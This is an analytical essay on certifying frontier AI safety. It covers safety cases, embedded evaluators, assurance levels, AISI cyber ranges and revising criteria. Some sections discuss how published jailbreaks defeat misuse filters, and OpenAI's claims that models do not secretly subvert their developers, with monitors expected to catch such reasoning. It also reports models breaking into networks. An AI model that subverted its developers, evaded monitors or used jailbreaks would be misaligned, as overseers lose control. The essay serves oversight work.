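A safety case starts from one main claim. The developer splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, and states the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims. Engineers often draw the result as a tree to show what depends on what. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence, including test results, comparisons with other systems, structured expert judgment and studies of a model's inner workings.

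The invented developer in the cyberattack example might make this its main claim: for six months after release, its model will give unskilled people very little help with serious cyberattacks beyond what they could get elsewhere.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows every route by which outsiders can use the model | An inventory of products and customer contracts | No salesperson has promised a customer an unfiltered version |
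| The filter blocks nearly all requests for help with attacks | 3,000 test requests, all blocked | **Weakest step:** real users' prompts will be no better than the testers' |
| The developer bans people who keep trying | Staged accounts, banned after 20 attempts on average | Attackers cannot cheaply open new accounts |
| The developer repairs newly found jailbreaks quickly | Records showing an average repair time of five days | Staff hear about a jailbreak soon after someone publishes it |
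| Nobody can steal the model and run it without the filter | A failed break-in by hired specialists | Real thieves are no more capable than the specialists |

The assumption about prompts is the weakest because beginners don't have to write their own. One expert can find a jailbreak and post it online for thousands of people to paste. The 3,000 clean tests support a failure rate below 0.1 percent for prompts like the testers' own, but they are almost no evidence about prompts written by an expert. If a working prompt appears online once a month and the developer takes five days to block each one, anyone could get past the filter on about 60 days a year, even though the test results and repair records are accurate.

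A certifier could find this gap by asking whether each piece of evidence, if accurate, would support its claim, and whether the smaller claims together would establish the main one. An auditor with a checklist would only confirm that the developer ran 3,000 tests. But another expert might consider the testers' prompts good enough and accept the same case.

### Testing whether models subvert their developers

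OpenAI has begun to use this kind of argument for a more difficult danger, a model that secretly works against its developer. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behavior emerges at each level of ability.

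Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI models, will test four of OpenAI's claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Much of the rest of the safety argument depends on the claim that a model's reasoning about subversion would be detectable. If a model could plan subversion without leaving traces, finding none in tests or internal use would mean little. Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, which showed that training can unintentionally weaken this claim. An assessor could therefore start by planting 100 examples of subversion in the records and counting how many the monitors catch. If they catch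 only 70, a report that models have attempted no subversion deserves much less trust.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends designing outside assessments to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Falsifying them will usually be easier. For example, one documented attempt would refute the claim about internal use. The four claims also don't specify a passing threshold, so Apollo will have to decide how strong a "strong" evaluation must be.

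### A sound conclusion from a weak argument

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and its experience shows how the kind of outside review Anthropic proposed in June 2026 can turn out.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) did not think the report supported that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

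METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported since the model's release that it had automated any key field. Without that additional evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

Anthropic would therefore have passed if the certifier judged the risk, but not if it judged the argument. The date matters too, because a certifier deciding at release would not have had months of experience with the model. Judging the argument is probably the better rule, because a developer that passes with a poor survey only because its model happens to be harmless has no reason to run a better survey before the next model, which may be harmful. Anthropic did plan changes in response to the criticism, and METR covered them in an updated review.

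METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew partly on non-public material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

That kind of access made a larger difference with the August report. In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low,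 but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A certifier working from a checklist would probably not check whether "not yet by a factor of 2" is a fair summary of 1.97.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The defense company BAE Systems and a team from the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod. Another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

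The Nimrod safety case took four years to produce, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultants' fees at more than £3 million. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

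Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The main objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence in favor and stop looking once they have enough. By the 3/n rule, even 30 years without a catastrophic fire would be consistent with a rate of one every ten years. An AI developer whose last five models caused no disaster could easily make the same mistake about the sixth.

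Critics also complain that writing the argument takes effort away from safety. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the Nimrod in describing a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so.

Defenders of safety cases can point to Haddon-Cave's own conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Lord Cullen, who led a British inquiry into a rail crash, similarly described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". But almost any method works if people use it with enough care, and a certifier has to be able to tell when they haven't.

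In the Nimrod case, that would not have been hard, because anyone who read the reports could have counted the open hazards. A regulator could therefore set concrete minimum requirements for a safety case, such as an owner and a deadline for every open hazard. Haddon-Cave also suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger rather than reassurance. Similarly, a certifier could write its own list of hazards before reading the developer's. Such rules would catch careless work, but a careful argument could satisfy them and still be wrong.

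### Four levels of confidence

Certifiers could also state how sure they are. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much an auditor has seen and how much it has taken on trust.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor assumes | Scope and duration | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, through an interface; a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements are true | One system, for a few weeks or months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
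| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals; test logs, decision records and safety cases; staff in several departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Every model in full; training data, internal safety discussions and any process the auditor asks to see | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All company activities, for several years | Several million dollars a year |
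| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records from the computing hardware; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | No one has a completely new way to evade the checks | All company activities, continuously, including attempts to hide them | Several million dollars a year |

Scope matters because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a well-behaved public product and misses a riskier internal one. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor would reproduce some of the developer's tests, check most or all of the developer's safety case, and confirm that customers use the same model the auditor examined.

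As of January 2026, no one had gone beyond AAL-1. AAL-3 is out of reach partly because the auditor would have to track the developer's computing closely enough to rule out large secret training runs, which is technically difficult. Someone other than the developer would also have to pay for the audit, and auditors would need secure ways to examine complete models without exposing them to theft. One such system, tested with Anthropic and AISI, had run only on small models that were not in commercial use.

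AAL-4 would need hardware that can prove what it has been used for, and probably government involvement. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon.

A higher-grade certificate can be more meaningful if its auditors catch more false claims. Suppose one safety claim in five is false, and auditors always pass the true ones. If they catch a quarter of the false claims, about 16 percent of the claims they pass will be false, compared with about 2 percent if they catch nine-tenths.

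But a higher assurance grade doesn't make an unimportant claim matter. An AAL-4 auditor could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer asked its model 500 cybersecurity questions, but this wouldn't make the developer any safer. The accountants' rule against offering weaker assurance on an unsuitable criterion applies here too. For most claims about frontier models, grading mainly makes the certifier more candid. That is still useful, because a reader who sees "limited assurance" has less reason to treat three weeks of tests as proof.

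### Inside the developers' offices

Outside evaluators have gained much more access this year. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes.

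OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four assessors, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. The terms differ considerably:

| Assessor and developer | Access | Scope | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, with internal data and staff interviews | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, among other risks | Anthropic can redact; METR can disclose that it did and whether it mattered |
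| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; six staff for four months | The four claims about subversion | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
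| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents, for six weeks | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture problems such as deception | OpenAI can redact; Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

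The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but only OpenAI and a safety committee of its foundation's board will see those results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses this restriction and describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve Transluce's staff and any request for more access, although Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

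If an OpenAI engineer mentions, for example, that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo Research can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of something true. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain the limits on Apollo's work as an essential part of the agreement.

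Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticizes Anthropic's arrangement on the grounds that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold suggests that those ties don't prevent criticism, but Gyges is right that METR works at Anthropic's invitation. Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment for these assessments, which removes one source of pressure, though a developer could still end their access.

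By the standards of January, METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes more than eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. But METR investigated one narrow subject rather than auditing the whole company.

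### Would another expert agree?

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. One benchmark suggested 1.9, and other analyses of it gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. A certifier could therefore honestly conclude either that the pace of progress had doubled or that it had not. METR's own team did not all agree on the main estimate, which Brinsa attributes to "most" of the staff who worked on it.

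Outsiders can't easily check which answer is better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused in a letter on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

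Releasing the evidence to a second team of experts would allow a real check, but the teams might still disagree. Suppose two certifiers have a 90 percent chance of agreeing about any one step of a safety case. If their judgments on different steps are independent, they will agree about every step of a five-step case 59 percent of the time, but only 12 percent for a 20-step case. Certifiers who disagree about some steps might still both reject the case, for different reasons. A checklist would produce much more agreement, but it would miss dangers that its writers had not anticipated.

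Certifiers could reduce the problem by recording a verdict and a reason for each step instead of only an overall grade. If two teams reviewed the same case separately, a regulator could then see which kinds of steps they disagree on. For the invented developer, both teams would probably agree on how long repairs take, because the logs record it, but they might well disagree about whether the testers' prompts were good enough. The regulator could then set an ordinary rule for repair time and have the experts concentrate on the prompts.

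## How can criteria change as the science does?

A rule about how quickly a developer repairs its filter could probably stay in place for years, but criteria that depend on what models can do become outdated much faster. For example, the UK's AISI measures hacking ability partly with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. In 2026, models beat these ranges about as fast as AISI could build them.

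### Eight months of cyber tests

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. The range had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network. It also warned that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

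Mythos Preview failed a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. By May, AISI had received a newer version of the model, which finished both ranges.

AISI then introduced a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

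AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the change since April is too large for these conditions to explain.

A certifier could have adopted this criterion in April 2026, with a review due a year later: "A model that finishes the 32-step range needs standard misuse filters. Stronger ones are unnecessary, because no model has broken into a hardened network." In December, the criterion would have required the same filters for Mythos Preview, which had beaten an easy network in three of ten attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had beaten a hard one every time. The reason for not requiring stronger filters would have been false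 since November at the latest, and the review would still have been four months away.

The certifier could try to allow for progress by setting its threshold well below the dangerous level. If ability doubles every D months, a threshold set at 1/m of the dangerous level gives this much warning:

months of warning = D × log₂(m)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A threshold set at one-third of the dangerous level would give 12.7 months of warning at the first rate, enough for an annual review, but only 7.4 months at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the second rate predicted. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that these models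 had "saturated" AISI's tests, which made forecasting even less reliable. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger, so this calculation is better for showing that reviews are too infrequent than for choosing a safe schedule.

The baseline for "material help" can also move within a year, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, keep improving. In tests during 2025, AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability, and it later found a smaller gap. It cautions that open-weight models may not match the more recent jumps as quickly.

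### Scheduled reviews and expiry dates

The simplest way to keep criteria current is to require regular review. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the July draft of California's SB 813 would have required the state commission to review its standards "at least annually". The commission would also have had to publish the dates on which it adopted and last revised each standard. The signed law requires the Government Operations Agency only to "regularly review" its requirements and criteria, and does not require it to publish revision dates.

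A duty to review standards every year would not have kept up with the cyber ranges, and a commission could have met it by readopting an old standard after a quick look. But anyone could have seen when a review was late. When the agency only has to hold "regular" reviews, nobody can show that it has missed one, since it could call every five years regular.

The commission would have reviewed criteria for AI systems, whereas the agency will review criteria for becoming an IVO. Each IVO chooses its own tests, so it could replace an outdated one within a week, which a commission could hardly do. But it reports changes only once a year, so it could also switch to an easier test in February and not tell the state until the following January.

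An expiry date puts more pressure on reviewers than a duty to review, because a criterion that nobody renews stops applying. But the date may arrive before a replacement is ready, and the certifier must then either stop certifying or extend the old criterion, which is easier. Zero Energy took five months to build, so a certifier that waits for a test to become useless before starting the next will have no suitable test for months. It should keep a harder test in reserve, although the best models may beat that one on first use too.

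### Reviews after a release or an incident

Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would prompt extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor things that can change daily, such as how a model responds to customers.

The events that should trigger a review are hard to define. A certifier that reviewed its findings only when a developer released a model under a new name would have missed the newer version of Mythos Preview, which kept its name but finished a range that the earlier version could not. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not agreed on how large a change in ability should require a new certificate. A certifier could run a fixed set of tests on every version that customers or staff receive, and start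 a review whenever the score rises by more than a stated amount. This would stop working once models solved nearly all the tests, because the score could then barely rise.

Incidents are harder to dispute, but they come too late to prevent the first harm, and they can prompt a change in criteria only if someone notices them. Anthropic took months to discover that its models had broken into outside companies.

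A certifier also needs to watch other developers. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber ability, then later announced that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra. That announcement was a good reason to review the cyber criteria for every developer, since rivals might soon reach the same level, but a trigger in one company's contract would not have required that wider review.

### Findings that lapse

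Brundage and colleagues also want each certificate to list the assumptions behind it, and to lose its status automatically when one of them fails. They call this "live certification". The certificate for the invented developer with the cyberattack claim might depend on three conditions:

- customers are using version 2.3 of the filter;
- the developer bans persistent attackers after no more than 25 attempts;
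- no published jailbreak keeps working for more than five days.

If a jailbreak still worked on the sixth day, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until it had investigated. Two certifiers with the same logs would probably agree that the developer had not met the condition.

The most important assumption in the developer's safety case, that attackers' prompts are no better than the testers', may be harder to monitor. A skilled criminal who finds a better prompt has no reason to publish it, and the certificate would stay valid because nobody else would know that the assumption was false.

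Adding more conditions makes a certificate more likely to lapse. If a certificate has ten independent conditions, each with a 5 percent chance of failing in a given month, it has about a 40 percent chance of lapsing in the first month. Customers would soon ignore the warnings. Brundage and colleagues advise auditors not to overreact to changes, but deciding which changes matter takes judgment, and certifiers may disagree.

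### Trying a criterion before relying on it

A pilot can reveal a bad criterion before anyone depends on it, but the signed version of SB 813 omits the voluntary pilots that the July draft included.

Because there are so few frontier developers, a pilot could establish little about how often certifiers agree. If two certifiers reached the same verdict on all six developers in a pilot, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 39 percent, by the same calculation used for clean safeguard trials. The pilot could still be useful, because even one disagreement can reveal an ambiguous word in the criteria.

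A pilot is too short to show that a criterion reduces the risk of rare catastrophes, and if it lasts a year, the models will have changed by the time it ends.

### Borrowing standards from someone else

Legislators can avoid rewriting technical rules by referring to an outside standard. California's agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and take account of "widely recognized industry standards" when revising those criteria. A law that names a particular edition of a standard will become outdated when that edition does. If the law refers to the latest edition, the organization that writes the standard can change what the law requires without a vote in the legislature.

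Formal standards bodies are slow, partly because they seek broad agreement. ISO has given its committees three years by default to develop a standard, or two on an accelerated track. At the final stages, two-thirds of the participating national members must vote in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. ISO normally asks its members at least every five years whether to keep, revise or withdraw a standard. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023, would be due for review by 2028. If members chose to revise it then and took the default three years, the new edition would appear in 2031. Members can start earlier if someone proposes it.

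Europe's AI Act depends heavily on such standards. If a company follows an official "harmonized" standard, regulators presume it complies with the matching parts of the law. In May 2023, the European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October. The first harmonized standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The rest are still in development, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

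EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes an October proposal by the Commission to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Companies could use interim documents to show compliance while the full standard was being developed, and the Commission could issue its own specifications as a fallback. The interim documents are probably the more useful change for AI, because a four-year process that began now would not finish until late 2030. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal.

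A slow standards process isn't necessarily open, either. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a November request that the public be given a clearer view of how the standards bodies work.

Private standards can change much faster. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company updates AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, every quarter. The April 15, 2026 update changed or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, according to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*. In the same quarter, a formal standards committee might still have been deciding whether to begin. But arc42's *AIUC-1* notes that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by a single small company. Such a company can quickly add a requirement after a new attack, but it can also quickly drop one that its customers dislike. A legislature could reduce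 that risk by accepting each new edition only after a public body has had, say, 60 days to object.

### When carmakers strengthened one side

Car crash tests show how an organization can revise a criterion after companies learn to pass it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes ratings. By the late 2000s, most cars did well in its main frontal test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits a barrier. But IIHS found that nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously hurt or killed people in well-rated cars involved only a front corner. An impact there can miss the car's main energy-absorbing structures.

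In 2012 IIHS added a "small overlap" test, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, two earned a "good" rating and one an "acceptable" rating. By 2016, 13 carmakers had responded by changing the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

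To find out whether passengers had benefited too, IIHS took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side. It found that some carmakers had strengthened only the side it had been testing. Only one of the seven would have earned a good rating on the passenger side, and a Toyota RAV4's structure was pushed in up to 13 inches further there than on the driver side.

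IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. From 2018, a car needed at least an acceptable passenger-side rating to win the institute's top award.

The original test was still useful. IIHS later found that drivers of cars with a "good" small-overlap rating were about 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a "poor" one. But IIHS found the passenger-side gap only because it tested something its own criterion didn't cover. An AI certifier that normally tests a misuse filter in English could occasionally make the same requests in Portuguese, or spread each one over ten messages. If the filter did much worse, the certifier would have a reason to expand the criterion.

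IIHS has also made a test harder after nearly every car could pass it. In 2021 it replaced its 2003 side-impact test with one that uses a heavier, faster barrier carrying 82 percent more energy. Only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested earned a good rating. AISI made a similar change when it moved from The Last Ones to Zero Energy, but IIHS had 18 years between versions. IIHS could also use records of real crashes to see which dangers remained, whereas certifiers of frontier models have to rely more on experts' guesses about what to test next.

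### How revision can go wrong

Companies can also use revisions to weaken a criterion. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it cited both immature science and competition, and outsiders could not easily tell how much each had mattered.

The European Union changed the AI Act this year for a similar mixture of reasons. The amending law cites missing standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems, while its supporters also spoke of reducing burdens and protecting competitiveness. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and wanted deeper changes. A supporter of strict rules could object to the same delay because it leaves people unprotected for longer.

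Certifiers can check whether new criteria are looser than the old ones by applying both to the same past cases. If a model that failed the old criterion passes the new one, the people who revised the criterion should have to give evidence that the old verdict was wrong, for example that the old test counted harmless answers as dangerous. The burden of complying may be a good reason to change a rule, but it isn't evidence that the model is safer than the certifier thought.

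Frequent revision is also hard on careful companies. A developer might spend five months building a monitoring system to meet a criterion, only for the certifier to replace that criterion in the sixth. After one or two such changes, the developer may wait for the next edition instead of preparing for the current one. A grace period helps, but it keeps the old criterion in use. If the grace period is six months and certificates last a year, some companies could hold certificates under the old criterion for 18 months after the revision. The cyber results changed completely in less than half that time. Certifiers could allow more time for changes that require new equipment or staff, and much less for running a new test on an existing model.

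Readers may also not know which edition a company passed. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published policies, recorded in August that the coding tool Cursor listed certificates for ISO/IEC 27001:2022, ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and AIUC-1. The AIUC-1 entry has no date, so a customer could not tell from the list whether the certificate reflected April's changes, and would have to ask Cursor for it. IIHS avoids this confusion by putting the year in the name of each award, so a 2016 award doesn't suggest that a car passed the passenger-side test.

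### What a revision record should contain

A certifier could make all these problems easier to spot by publishing a short record with every revision. The record below is an invented example for a cyber criterion.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Edition and dates | Edition 4, adopted December 15, 2026; applies to assessments from January 15, 2027 |
| Old wording | "A model that finishes the 32-step range needs standard misuse filters." |
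| New wording | Adds: "A model that compromises a hardened network also needs identity checks on users who request advanced cyber help." |
| Evidence | Two models compromised AISI's hardened range in every completed run |
| Effect on past cases | Of eight models that passed edition 3, two would now fail; no model that failed would now pass |
| Who took part | The certifier's cyber team proposed the change; two developers asked for a six-month delay; the panel voted 5 to 2 for one month |
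| Old certificates | All edition 3 certificates must show the edition number and end by June 15, 2027 |
| Next review | June 2027, or as soon as any model compromises a network with active defenders |

The effect on past cases is probably the most useful entry, because it lets readers see whether the criterion has become stricter even if they don't understand the technical wording. The certifier should also record reviews that end without a change. Otherwise readers can't tell whether experts recently reviewed an unchanged criterion or forgot about it.

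For secret test questions, the certifier could publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed list. If a developer later suspected that someone had changed the questions after seeing its results, an inspector could check the list against the fingerprint.

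## Should certification wait, and how much legal weight should it carry meanwhile?

A good revision record helps certifiers replace bad criteria, but lawmakers could avoid many bad criteria by waiting to adopt any. Shortly before California passed SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, urged the state to wait. It wrote to Senator McNerney on August 25 that a state scheme for IVOs "remains premature". Amendments had removed the bill's standards commission the day before.

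### The case for waiting

The alliance worries that the state will favor particular methods too early. The right way to audit an AI system depends on the system, the risk, the setting and the reason for the audit, and auditors are still working out how. Suppose the first three IVOs all test misuse filters with fixed lists of single requests. Even if no law required that test, customers and courts would learn to ask for it, and developers would build their filters to pass it. The test would then be hard to replace, because a later certifier that spread its attacks over long conversations would have to persuade everyone to pay for an unfamiliar one.

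State designation could also make weak certifiers look reliable. The alliance points out that an IVO does not need minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation from a recognized body or independent validation of its methods. Customers, courts and the public may trust it anyway because the state chose it. California must publish a disclaimer that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system or model, but the disclaimer does not cover the IVOs.

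States may also adopt conflicting standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), TechNet, another trade association, said that Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut a pilot program. If one state's certifiers rewarded models for refusing doubtful requests and another's penalized unnecessary refusals, a developer might have to run two versions of the same filter.

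Finally, voluntary audits could become compulsory in practice. No California company has to hire an IVO, but because a court may consider an audit, a company's lawyers might recommend one as a precaution. Once most large developers had been audited, a jury might wonder why the defendant had not. The alliance asked the legislature to state that the lack of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. The signed law says only that it does not create liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard.

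*California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, a mostly sympathetic Reason Foundation commentary on the 2025 bill, gives the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. The authority grew out of voluntary associations that the federal government gradually empowered to make and enforce rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against it in a dispute over expelling a brokerage without adequate government oversight.

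The California Chamber of Commerce objected mainly to the commission in the July version of SB 813. It argued that the commission's seven members could not know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transportation, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It also complained that the bill left unclear whether the standards would be advisory or binding, and whether the commission would have to follow the state's usual public notice and comment process.

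Removing the commission dealt with the Chamber's main objection, but it left more room for the uneven certifiers that worry the alliance. The Government Operations Agency will publish criteria that every IVO must meet, but the state will no longer write the standards that IVOs use to assess AI systems. Each IVO will instead propose its own methods, which also makes lock-in less of a danger under the signed law.

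### What the objectors want instead

The Chamber would leave standards to established organizations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. The alliance also prefers international standards, such as those from ISO and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It notes that one ISO/IEC committee has already published more than 20 AI standards.

For high-risk uses of AI, the alliance would have the law require companies to have a risk management program and conduct an impact assessment. The program could be based on the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. In the impact assessment, a company would examine how a system could harm people and how it will reduce those harms.

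These tools could help a bank find out that its lending software treats some applicants unfairly. They are less suited to the invented developer's claim about cyberattacks, because the alliance has in mind AI that makes important decisions about consumers. The developer would also be assessing itself, so the public would still have to trust its judgment that its filter was good enough. International standards might eventually provide an outside benchmark, but they take years to write.

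The alliance represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but not all of them agree with it. OpenAI supported SB 813 and its companion bill on auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements.

### The case for starting

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) argues that uncertainty about the right standards is a reason to start testing, since the way to learn which standards would work is to build a prototype testing regime and study the results. Companies would first do practice runs, some with outside oversight, to find out whether the tests were effective and feasible and whether a third party could validate them. The law would require only a small set of tests, partly because regulations are hard to remove once passed.

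According to Anthropic, a test that is easy to run but does not measure safety would achieve nothing, and an accurate but very demanding test would favor the richest companies. Legislators can't easily tell in advance whether a test has either problem. No one can learn how often two certifiers agree until both have examined the same developer. The alliance wants methods to be independently validated before the state designates an IVO, but validating them requires trying them on real developers.

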